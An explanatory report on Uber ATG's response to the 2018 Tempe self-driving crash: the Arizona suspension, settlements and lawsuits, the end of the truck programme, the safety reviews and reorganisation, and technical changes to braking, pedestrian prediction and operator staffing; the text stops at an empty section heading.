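# How Uber's self-driving unit responded to the 2018 Tempe death

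## The suspension, the settlement and Uber's exit from Arizona and trucking

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) developed the company's self-driving vehicles. Uber founded the group in 2015 and based it in Pittsburgh. It grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 by March 2018, working on both cars and heavy trucks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, gives these figures in its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. ATG's test cars drove themselves on public roads while an employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

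On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system (ADS), the sensors, computers and software that drove the car, detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design left emergency braking in such a case to the operator. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the collision.

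In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. ATG contributed through poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture, the shared values, habits and skills that determine how an organisation handles risk. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's Department of Transportation (ADOT) did not sufficiently oversee automated-vehicle testing.

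### The halt and the governor's letter

Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads immediately. The NTSB's main report dates the stop to 19 March and its operations report to 18 March, a small difference since the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, listed Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto among the cities where testing ended. ATG told the NTSB that this was a precaution while it evaluated its testing procedures, organisation and safety culture.

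A week later, on 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, wrote to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that he had directed ADOT to suspend the company's ability to test and operate self-driving cars on the state's roads. Schwartz (2018) reported in *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars* that Ducey called the video of the crash, which Tempe police had already released, "disturbing and alarming". Ducey wrote that he expected companies testing in Arizona to put public safety first and that the crash was "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation".

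Uber had already parked its cars, so the letter did not take any off the road. Before the letter, Uber could have resumed driving in Arizona once its own review satisfied it, but from 26 March it also needed the state's consent. The Phoenix television station KSAZ described the suspension as indefinite in *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). Uber replied that it had "proactively suspended" operations in all cities and would keep talking to the governor's office.

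The letter was also a political reversal for Ducey. Uber had moved cars to Arizona from San Francisco in late 2016, after California regulators shut down its fleet there for lacking the proper permits. Schwartz recalled that Ducey had welcomed the company "with open arms and wide open roads".

Arizona had required very little of Uber. Ducey's Executive Order 2015-09, which took effect in August 2015, allowed companies to test self-driving cars, even empty ones, provided that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply to ADOT first. In the order, Ducey also told state agencies to take any steps needed to support testing.

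Governor Doug Ducey revised the rules on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, in Executive Order 2018-04. A company that wanted to test with nobody in the car now had to declare in writing to the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) that the car complied with federal safety standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe state if its automated driving system failed, and met the requirements for registration, licensing and insurance. ADOT had no process for verifying any of this. A company that kept a person in the car did not have to send a statement and only had to follow existing federal and state law and ADOT's regulations and policies. The NTSB found that Uber never submitted a statement or an application to ADOT for its testing in Tempe because it always had an operator in the car.

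Ducey accused Uber of failing to meet an expectation, perhaps because Arizona had few specific rules on testing that he could have accused it of breaking. The NTSB at one point writes that ADOT "revoked" Uber's testing privilege, but Arizona had no system of testing permits.

The suspension also applied only to Uber, and it left in place the light oversight that the NTSB counted among the factors contributing to the crash. In November 2019 the board found that Arizona had still not changed its requirements, and that other developers could test there in the same way Uber had at the time of the crash. Ducey had ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility in October 2018 to carry out research and help the state develop policy recommendations, but the NTSB still criticised Arizona's "inaction". It recommended that the state require developers to apply before testing, with a plan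 for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate each application.

There is no sign that Arizona ever lifted the suspension. Within two months, Uber announced that it would not return to the state whatever the federal investigation found, so the suspension then made little practical difference.

Uber gave up its right to test in California by choosing not to renew a permit that was due to expire on 31 March 2018, TribLive reported. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote to Uber on 27 March that it would need a new permit to resume testing there, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Brian Soublet, the department's deputy director, added that any application would have to address "any follow-up analysis or investigations" of the Tempe crash and might require a meeting. California could set those terms easily because it already ran a permit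 system. Arizona had no equivalent, although Ducey's 2015 order left ADOT's director free to write additional rules.

### The settlement, the later claims and the prosecutor's decision

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of her death. Their lawyer, Cristina Perez Hesano, confirmed the agreement on the night of 28 March, as Neuman reported in *Uber Reaches Settlement With Family Of Arizona Woman Killed By Driverless Car*. She said only that the matter "has been resolved". Uber declined to comment, and there was no indication that the relatives had filed a lawsuit, according to AP's *Lawyer for Victim's Family Says Matter With Uber 'Resolved'*.

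Neither side disclosed the terms, so the public does not know how much Uber paid, whether it accepted any responsibility, or whether the husband and daughter agreed to stay silent. Uber settled before federal investigators published even their preliminary findings. Without a lawsuit, these two relatives had no opportunity to question the company's staff or obtain its documents in court.

The settlement did not include Herzberg's mother, father and son, who hired a Phoenix lawyer, Patrick McGroder. He said that it did not affect their case, according to Insurance Journal's *More Relatives of Victim of Uber Driverless Car Crash Hire Lawyer* (2018). McGroder had sent Uber a letter saying that he represented them, and he described the work as "in the initial stages of investigation".

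On 18 September 2018 the husband, Rolf Ziemann, and the daughter, Christine Wood, filed a claim for $10 million against the state of Arizona, $5 million for each of them, arguing that Ducey's permissive rules had failed to keep the roads safe. Phoenix New Times obtained the claim under public records law. They also claimed $10 million from the city of Tempe. Insurance Journal, citing the Arizona Republic, dated that claim to the autumn of 2018, while the broadcaster KTAR dated it to early February 2019.

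Ziemann and Wood's claim against Tempe concerned an X-shaped strip of red brick across the wide median next to the crash site. They argued that the city had created a danger by laying what amounted to a path where people were not supposed to cross. The NTSB agreed that the brickwork looked like a pathway. But the median also had four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, the nearest of which was 380 feet away, and investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. The board did not list the brickwork as a contributing factor in the crash. Tempe later replaced it with rocks and made the warning signs double-sided.

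Arizona requires such a claim before a lawsuit. The city had not responded when Insurance Journal reported on the claim. On 18 March 2019, the first anniversary of the death, Ziemann and Wood sued both Tempe and the state for wrongful death. They argued that any oversight by the state's committee or its agencies had been "insufficient", according to KTAR's *Family of woman hit, killed by self-driving Uber sues Tempe, state*. Eight months later the NTSB reached a similar conclusion about ADOT, but this was of limited use to the plaintiffs because federal law bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

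By then Uber also knew that it would not face criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, made the decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had a potential conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, she announced that her office had reviewed the evidence and found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Polk left the matter of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, open. Meyer (2019) explained in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* that Polk wanted police to investigate further and an expert to work out from the video what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

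The state later prosecuted Vasquez in Maricopa County, where her lawyers filed a *Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*.

Polk's letter addressed whether Uber had committed a crime, not how safely it had run its tests. The NTSB, which does not assign blame or legal liability, investigated why the crash happened and found that problems within ATG explained much of it.

### The closure in Tempe

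Uber closed its Tempe operation on 23 May 2018, after the cars had stood idle for about nine weeks. The company said that for the time being it wanted to test close to its engineering offices in Pittsburgh, to help avoid future incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). This made some sense, because the Tempe site ran cars on the road to gather data for improving the software, while much of the core development took place in Pittsburgh. But Uber could not use the Tempe site anyway, and leaving meant it did not have to persuade Ducey to let it back.

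Vehicle operators lost the most from the closure, though sources disagree about how many there were. *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) cited an Arizona Republic report that Uber had terminated 300 test drivers that day. The NTSB counted 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash, along with 16 supervisors and a site manager, and dated the terminations to 1 June. Newspapers may have counted all the site's staff as drivers, which would explain part of the gap, since adding the supervisors, manager and administrative employees to the NTSB's count of operators brings it closer to 300. The dates could differ because one is the day of the announcement and the other is the last day of employment. Vasquez, whom Uber had suspended after the crash, lost her job with the other operators.

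The sources differ more on the number of cars. Schwartz reported in March 2018 that about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, or around 100. The NTSB found 40 test vehicles at the Tempe site, the only one of ATG's five locations in Arizona. The NTSB's figures deserve more weight because its investigators visited the site and an ATG manager served on the group that examined the company's operations. On either count, Uber gave up a large road-testing operation. Testing also took a lot of human labour, with 254 operators for 40 cars running in three shifts a day.

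### The end of the truck programme

On 30 July 2018 Uber stopped developing self-driving trucks as well. The programme came from Otto, a start-up that Anthony Levandowski, Lior Ron and others founded in early 2016. Uber bought it nine months later in a deal worth more than $500 million, according to AFP's *Uber hits brakes on self-driving trucks* (2018). Fleishman recalled in *Uber Puts the Brakes on Self-Driving Truck Program That Spurred Lawsuit* (2018) that Otto drew early attention in October 2016 with a 120-mile autonomous delivery.

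Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, explained the decision to AFP by saying that Uber had just returned to public roads in Pittsburgh and that the best way to build on that was to have "our entire team's energy and expertise focused on this effort". However, Uber did not resume testing in self-driving mode until 20 December. Uber said it would move the truck staff to cars, find them other posts or offer them severance. It kept its relationships with truck manufacturers and did not rule out a return to trucks.

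Meyhofer did not mention the crash in that statement, but it probably contributed to the decision. Four months after Herzberg's death, ATG had no cars driving themselves on public roads, and it had to change both the cars and the way it supervised them before it could start again. Engineers who understood automated driving were more useful on that work than on trucks.

The lawsuit from Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a project at Google, probably mattered less directly. Waymo had accused Levandowski, who once worked on that project, of taking trade secrets about lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, for use at Otto and Uber. The companies settled in February 2018, during the trial according to AFP, although Fleishman wrote that the case never went to trial. Uber gave Waymo equity worth $244.8 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out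 of its hardware and software. Uber could have dropped the trucks then if the lawsuit alone had made them untenable, but it kept them for about five more months. The dispute did contribute to a loss of leadership. Uber had fired Levandowski, and Otto's three other founders had all left by April 2018, Ron reportedly in the weeks after the crash.

The evidence of slow progress comes mostly from the cars. A week after the crash, KSAZ relayed a New York Times report, based on Uber's own documents, that the cars had trouble with construction zones and needed far more human intervention than competitors' cars. Those problems would have been a reason to assign more people to the cars, but they are little evidence of how well the trucks drove.

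Uber also had a commercial reason to close the truck programme, because Uber Freight, its booking service for truckers, matched human drivers with loads and did not depend on self-driving trucks. Uber said that Freight's load volume had doubled every quarter, so closing the programme lost the company little business in the short run. Most likely, the crash forced ATG to choose where to put its engineers, and the truck programme was the easiest thing to give up because it had lost its founders and no existing Uber business needed it.

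## The safety reviews and the new safety department

At the time of the crash, nobody at ATG had the sole job of assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB found that the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager. ATG had a System Safety team that worked on the technology, and Uber had a separate safety team for its ride-hailing business. The safety gap was in operations, meaning how ATG chose, trained and supervised the people in the cars.

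ATG also had no formal safety plan, a document setting out who must assess which risks. It relied instead on Uber's eight company "norms", according to the NTSB. None of them mentions safety. The first is "We do the right thing. Period." and the last begins "We make bold bets."

ATG applied its existing rules unevenly. Its drug policy, modelled on the federal rules for commercial drivers, required tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents. Practice differed between sites, and ATG tested nobody before hiring who started after May 2017. Rafaela Vasquez, hired that June, never took a test, not even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB ruled out operator impairment as a factor, but it took the missing tests as evidence of a poor commitment to safety. ATG had no fatigue policy, only a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that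 tired operators could go home without penalty.

Safety was also missing from ATG's bonus criteria, which were professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Vasquez earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Former employees recalled in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) that company leaders wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. The manager who ran the testing also had to judge whether it was safe.

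### The email of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager on Uber's self-driving trucks, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. The Information made the email public in December 2018 in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quoted his estimate that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February". Miller added that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions.

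Miller also asked for a second operator in each car and a much smaller fleet, Wired reported. According to Packt Hub, he wanted everyone on the project, from developers to operators, to have the authority to ground the fleet, and more staff to have access to the incident database.

Other evidence supports much of this. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the fatal collision was far from the Tempe fleet's first crash. Miller may have overstated his case on discipline. ATG's policy was to dismiss anyone who handled a phone while operating a car. Of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. That is more than "rarely", but well short of what the policy required.

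Uber told Corbett that its internal safety review had included the information in Miller's email. People who spoke to The Information likewise said that his concerns came up in a review after the crash. Neither account covers the five days between the email and Herzberg's death. ATG could not have hired and trained a second operator for every car in that time, but it could have parked part of the fleet immediately, as it parked the whole fleet after the crash. According to Gizmodo, Miller sent the email just before leaving for another job, so he was not there to press his concerns.

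### The internal audit

After the crash, ATG audited itself through three working groups, which covered operations, technical matters and the organisation. The NTSB lists their main recommendations. The groups advised ATG to add an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent, and to expand its set of test-track trials. They also advised it to reassess how it selected and trained operators, look for better ways to keep them alert, tighten the rules on personal devices and change its performance measures to reward safety. Finally, they recommended building risk management into every phase of its work before going back on the road.

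The auditors wanted ATG to "consistently require" software to pass the track trials and offline tests before it reached public roads, which suggests that ATG had sometimes skipped them. They also called for a formal process to approve and test any change to the operator's controls and displays before the whole fleet received it. ATG probably had no such process in autumn 2017, when it gave operators a new tablet for logging events and then used the simpler logging as a reason to cut the crew from two people to one.

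The audit also recommended improving "the overall software system design", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Uber said that its engineers had since shortened the system's delay between detecting something and reacting to it.

ATG's engineers were well placed to find faults of this kind, but less so to judge their managers. Meyhofer, who had received Miller's warning, still ran the group.

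### The review by LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart

Uber hired the law firm LeClairRyan for an outside review, which the firm led with Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman whom Uber had retained in May 2018. The review covered ATG's safety policies, processes, procedures and culture, according to The Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. That scope did not require the reviewers to determine whether the software could recognise a pedestrian.

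The reviewers were lawyers with experience at the NTSB, the federal Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). They advised Uber to learn from aviation, nuclear power and shipping. These are reasonable models, since people in all three supervise machinery that seldom fails but can do great harm when it does. The comparison is limited, though, because ATG was testing unfinished software among pedestrians, while airlines fly certified aircraft. The reviewers acknowledged that real-world testing combined with human monitoring of very reliable systems "is a scenario with very little precedent".

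The reviewers' first recommendation was that ATG develop a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide method of managing risk, with help from people who had built one before. They wanted senior managers for operational safety and for operator training to lead this work with the existing head of system safety. They also recommended proficiency tests, recurrent training and unannounced checks for operators, and more ways for staff to give feedback to management. Finally, they asked ATG to make sure that every post had a complete and current job description. This mattered because ATG had grown very quickly and had left the safety manager's duties with someone who already had another job.

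They also warned Uber that this would take time. Quoting James Reason, a British expert on human error, they wrote that a safety culture grows out of practical measures and collective learning and does not spring up "ready-made from the organizational equivalent of a near-death experience", the Los Angeles Times reported.

The review's independence is open to question because Uber commissioned it, paid for it and chose the reviewers, and because a law firm owes duties to its client. Hart's background is a further complication, since his former agency was investigating the same crash. He knew what its investigators tend to look for, which could help ATG fix the right problems but could equally help it prepare for criticism. Brad Templeton, who had previously advised ATG, noted in *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* that the review had gone through a law firm and hoped that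 it had included some technical consultants.

The best check on the reviewers is the NTSB's own report, which came out a year later and which Uber did not pay for. In it, the NTSB criticised many of the same things: the lack of a qualified safety manager, weak supervision of operators and policies that ATG did not enforce. That agreement supports the reviewers' findings, but the two inquiries were not fully separate. The NTSB had the external review in its files, and its investigators told ATG about safety problems while their own work was still under way. The NTSB also named ATG's safety culture as a contributor to the death, which a set of recommendations to a client does not do.

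Uber published the review around the end of October 2018, at about the same time as its voluntary safety self-assessment. The Eno Center for Transportation noted that five other developers had already released self-assessments, but none had published an external review of its safety culture alongside. The review gave outsiders a list of promises to hold Uber to, and the NTSB later compared ATG's changes with it, but most readers had no way to do the same. Templeton thought that only someone inside Uber could tell whether the company had really changed. Joan Claybrook, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, under President Carter, told the Los Angeles Times that safety had never been Uber's top priority. She said it would be "fantastic" if Uber became a leader in safety, but "they'd have to do it seriously".

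### The new department

ATG's main organisational change was to move responsibility for safety away from the people who ran the tests. It set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management, and moved the operational safety and training teams there from operations. It hired a specialist from aviation to lead operational safety, who had already introduced a safety management system (SMS) at a previous employer. The new lead reported to the head of safety, and the operational safety team was independent of the groups that developed and tested the software.

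Trainers' worries did not stop ATG from cutting the crew to one in 2017. Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw operator training in Tempe, told Wired that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the cut. Under the new reporting line, trainers with the same worry would take it to the head of safety, who does not have to deliver test miles. How much this helps depends on whether the head of safety can win an argument with the engineers, which the new structure does not guarantee.

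ATG also introduced "concern reporting", under which any employee can raise a safety issue and request that testing stop. Uber said in November 2018 that staff could report anonymously and were already doing so. Miller had proposed a stronger measure, which would have let anyone on the project ground the fleet. A reporting channel would not have solved Miller's own problem, since he had emailed the head of ATG directly. The new system is an improvement only if managers have to respond to the reports. Uber did say that its senior leaders, from Dara Khosrowshahi down, were now reviewing self-driving safety more often.

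On 3 December 2018 Uber confirmed that it had hired Nat Beuse from NHTSA, where he had led vehicle safety research, including work on automated vehicles. By 2020 he was ATG's head of safety, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Uber confirmed the hire a month after it published its self-assessment and 17 days before it resumed testing. Beuse therefore joined too late to have shaped most of the restart plan, and his influence would show mainly in what ATG did afterwards.

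ATG had good reason to hire Beuse. It had put a manager with no safety training in charge of safety, and Beuse knew the field as well as almost anyone in government. But NHTSA needed him too. It had no safety standards for automated driving and did not evaluate the self-assessments that companies submitted, which the NTSB criticised in 2019. Evaluating them properly would take people with Beuse's knowledge, and he now worked for a company that had just submitted one. Uber had also engaged Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, which was investigating the company. None of this shows that either man acted improperly, but much of the expertise behind Uber's recovery came from the public bodies that outsiders relied on to judge it.

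### The safety management system

The reviewers' first recommendation, a safety management system (SMS), took the longest to carry out. ATG's ban on phones at the wheel shows what each of an SMS's four parts does.

Safety policy sets the rules and assigns responsibility for them. ATG had banned hand-held phones before the crash, but the ban was in a general booklet, and operators did not sign it separately. Safety risk management means looking for new dangers, especially when something changes, and adding protection against them. Removing the second operator was such a change because it left one person alone for hours with a car that mostly drove itself, which makes automation complacency more likely.

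Safety assurance means continually checking whether the protections work. ATG had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Safety promotion covers training and communication. ATG had at least put up posters in Tempe telling operators that their phones could wait. Flavio Beltran, the operator who designed the poster, told Wired that he later lost his job for taking a photo with his phone at work. He blamed himself, but said he would never have done it with a second person in the car.

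By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, ATG had fixed several of these weaknesses. Operators signed the phone policy individually, a second person rode in the car, and a new camera system alerted supervisors when the driver looked away. ATG also gave investigators records showing that it now ran drug tests before hiring and at random.

The SMS as a whole was much less advanced. According to the NTSB, it was "in its infancy" when investigators visited ATG's headquarters on 9 May 2019, more than a year after the crash. The head of operational safety told them the full rollout could take four or five years. By the time of the visit, ATG had been testing on public roads again for almost five months.

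In November 2019 the NTSB concluded that ATG's plan for an SMS, together with closer oversight of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies in risk management that had contributed to the crash. The board thought that the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit of anything ATG had done. However, the SMS was still a plan, and investigators knew about it largely from ATG's own presentation. The board recommended that ATG complete the system with all four parts, but could not require it to do so.

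ATG reported some progress when it updated its self-assessment in 2020. The new version described additional internal procedures for managing safety and an independent advisory board on safety and responsibility, according to Transport Topics. ATG had expected to finish the SMS by 2024, but in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the group to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer.

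## Changes to the car and to the people supervising it

ATG's cars resumed driving themselves on public roads on 20 December 2018, with new software, Volvo's own emergency brakes switched on and two people in the front seats. ATG had planned some of these changes before the crash as part of ordinary development, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which does not identify them.

### Volvo's emergency brakes

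Volvo fits the XC90 with City Safety, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. The braking part, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, can detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as other cars. In ATG's cars, it worked normally while a person was driving but switched off whenever the ADS took control.

Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose between the two systems if both called for braking at once. Uber officials made the same point more loosely in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), saying Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

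These were real engineering problems, but ATG solved them within nine months of the crash. It moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system should take priority. The collision warning and AEB now stay on in both modes.

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety working. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the video. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In the real crash, the ADS sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

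That result probably makes City Safety look somewhat better than it was. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady pace. City Safety also worked for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at that moment. It could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave about 15 mph at impact.

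But outside tests also suggest that Volvo's system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thought Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

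The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that keeping it on reduces that risk. Automatic emergency braking is useful largely because it is separate from the automated driving system and has its own sensors, so it can still react to a person ATG's software has misidentified.

### Action suppression

ATG's software defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk), to avoid a collision. When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay ATG called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. ATG expected the operator to take over if necessary, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

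If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked hard only when doing so within those limits would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

ATG was worried about false alarms. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* says Uber told investigators early on that it kept emergency braking off while the computer was driving to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed sudden braking.

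The rule against braking to soften an unavoidable crash is harder to defend, because by the time it applied, the software had already spent a second checking that the hazard was real. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might make technical sense in a system under development, but found that this rule made testing more dangerous.

ATG shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The car now brakes hard even when it can only reduce the force of a collision, and ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

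A simplified calculation shows how much this could have mattered in Tempe. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. The car was then about 22.3 metres from Herzberg, based on the speeds in the NTSB's data. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at 7 m/s² the car needed 19.3² ÷ 14, or about 27 metres. It could not stop in time within ATG's limits, so it did not brake hard.

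Full braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But at the old jerk limit they would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. At the new limit they take 0.35 seconds.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Actual crash, with no emergency braking | 39 mph |
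| Up to 0.71 g, with the old jerk limit | 30 to 35 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, with the new jerk limit | 22 to 23 mph |
| 0.71 g immediately | 17 mph |

The ranges depend on whether one counts the gentle slowing already under way for a planned right turn. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, Humphreys similarly estimated that the car could have slowed to 24 mph, which he said would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. None of these figures accounts for the extra time a slower car would have given her to get out of the way.

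ATG had to remove both the delay and the ban on softening a collision. With the delay still in place, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake, enough to slow by about 3 mph.

The 0.71 g cap on braking also mattered. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. The delay while the brakes built up force would probably have used up that small margin. The NTSB lists no change to the cap, which is another reason to keep Volvo's stronger system switched on.

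At 25 mph, the top speed in ATG's Pittsburgh tests, the car needs about 9 metres to stop when braking at 0.71 g. It travels about 13 metres in 1.2 seconds, so it would have enough room to stop even if it detected a hazard as late as the car in Tempe did.

ATG told investigators that removing the delay, together with its other changes, had not increased false alarms or hard braking for imaginary hazards. That result applied only up to 25 mph, so ATG had not shown that it could do without the delay at the speeds it used in Tempe. At 45 mph, the car has to judge objects from further away, and unnecessary braking is more dangerous for the traffic behind.

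### Predicting where a pedestrian will go

Better braking would have helped only in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than four seconds earlier, but the software could not predict her path.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. It normally predicted, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was trying to cross, and could predict such a crossing only if it recognised the person as a pedestrian and tracked them continuously. It treated unidentified objects as stationary.

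In Tempe the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as an unknown object at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. With each change it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a newly detected object. For most of that time it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, while she was walking steadily into the car's path.

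ATG knew that people jaywalked. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that ATG should have anticipated the software's limitations and protected against them.

The software now keeps an object's previous positions when it changes the object's classification, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross mid-block. Keeping the positions is probably the more useful change, because it helps even when the software cannot identify the object, while the new prediction helps only once the software has recognised a pedestrian.

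When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. ATG reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. At 88 metres, the car had about three times the distance it needed to stop.

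The test is good evidence that ATG fixed the particular failure that killed Herzberg, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. ATG ran the test itself, on a crash it had been studying for months, and reported a result only for Herzberg's recorded movements. The new version also included other changes, so the test cannot show how much each one contributed.

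### From vehicle operators to mission specialists

On 11 July 2018 Uber told about 100 vehicle operators that it was eliminating their jobs, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Lays Off Self-Driving Car Safety Drivers in Pittsburgh*. It planned to replace them with about 55 "mission specialists", who would work on both the test track and the road and give developers more technical feedback. Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that all 100 operators worked in Pittsburgh. CBS News' *Uber Eliminates 100 Positions, Some In Pittsburgh* reported that only some did, and StateScoop reported that most worked in Pittsburgh and others in San Francisco.

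Uber had kept the operators on paid leave since the crash. They had first priority for the new role, but with about 55 posts, at least 45 of them could not have moved into it. Testing would also be on a much smaller scale. With two people in each car, 55 specialists could staff at most 27 cars at a time, and fewer if they worked in shifts.

Before ATG cut its crews from two people to one, the second operator logged events on a laptop. ATG told the NTSB that combining the jobs let it put more cars on the road. A source told Quartz that Uber had presented the single operator as a step towards cars with nobody in them, but had also admitted wanting to save money.

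The NTSB noted that even with the new tablet, a lone operator had to look away from the road to log events. Nobody else was there to spot a hazard or remind the operator to pay attention. Uber conceded in its published safety plan that switching to one operator had been a mistake, Templeton noted in *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*.

When ATG resumed testing, it again put two people in each car. The pilot, behind the wheel, concentrates on driving safely, while the co-pilot monitors the system and takes notes on a laptop, according to Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019). The NTSB also describes the co-pilot as a second lookout, although someone typing notes cannot watch the road all the time. Having a colleague in the next seat makes it much harder to watch television on a phone, and Uber told Automotive World that the two could help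 each other stay alert.

### Training, hours and monitoring

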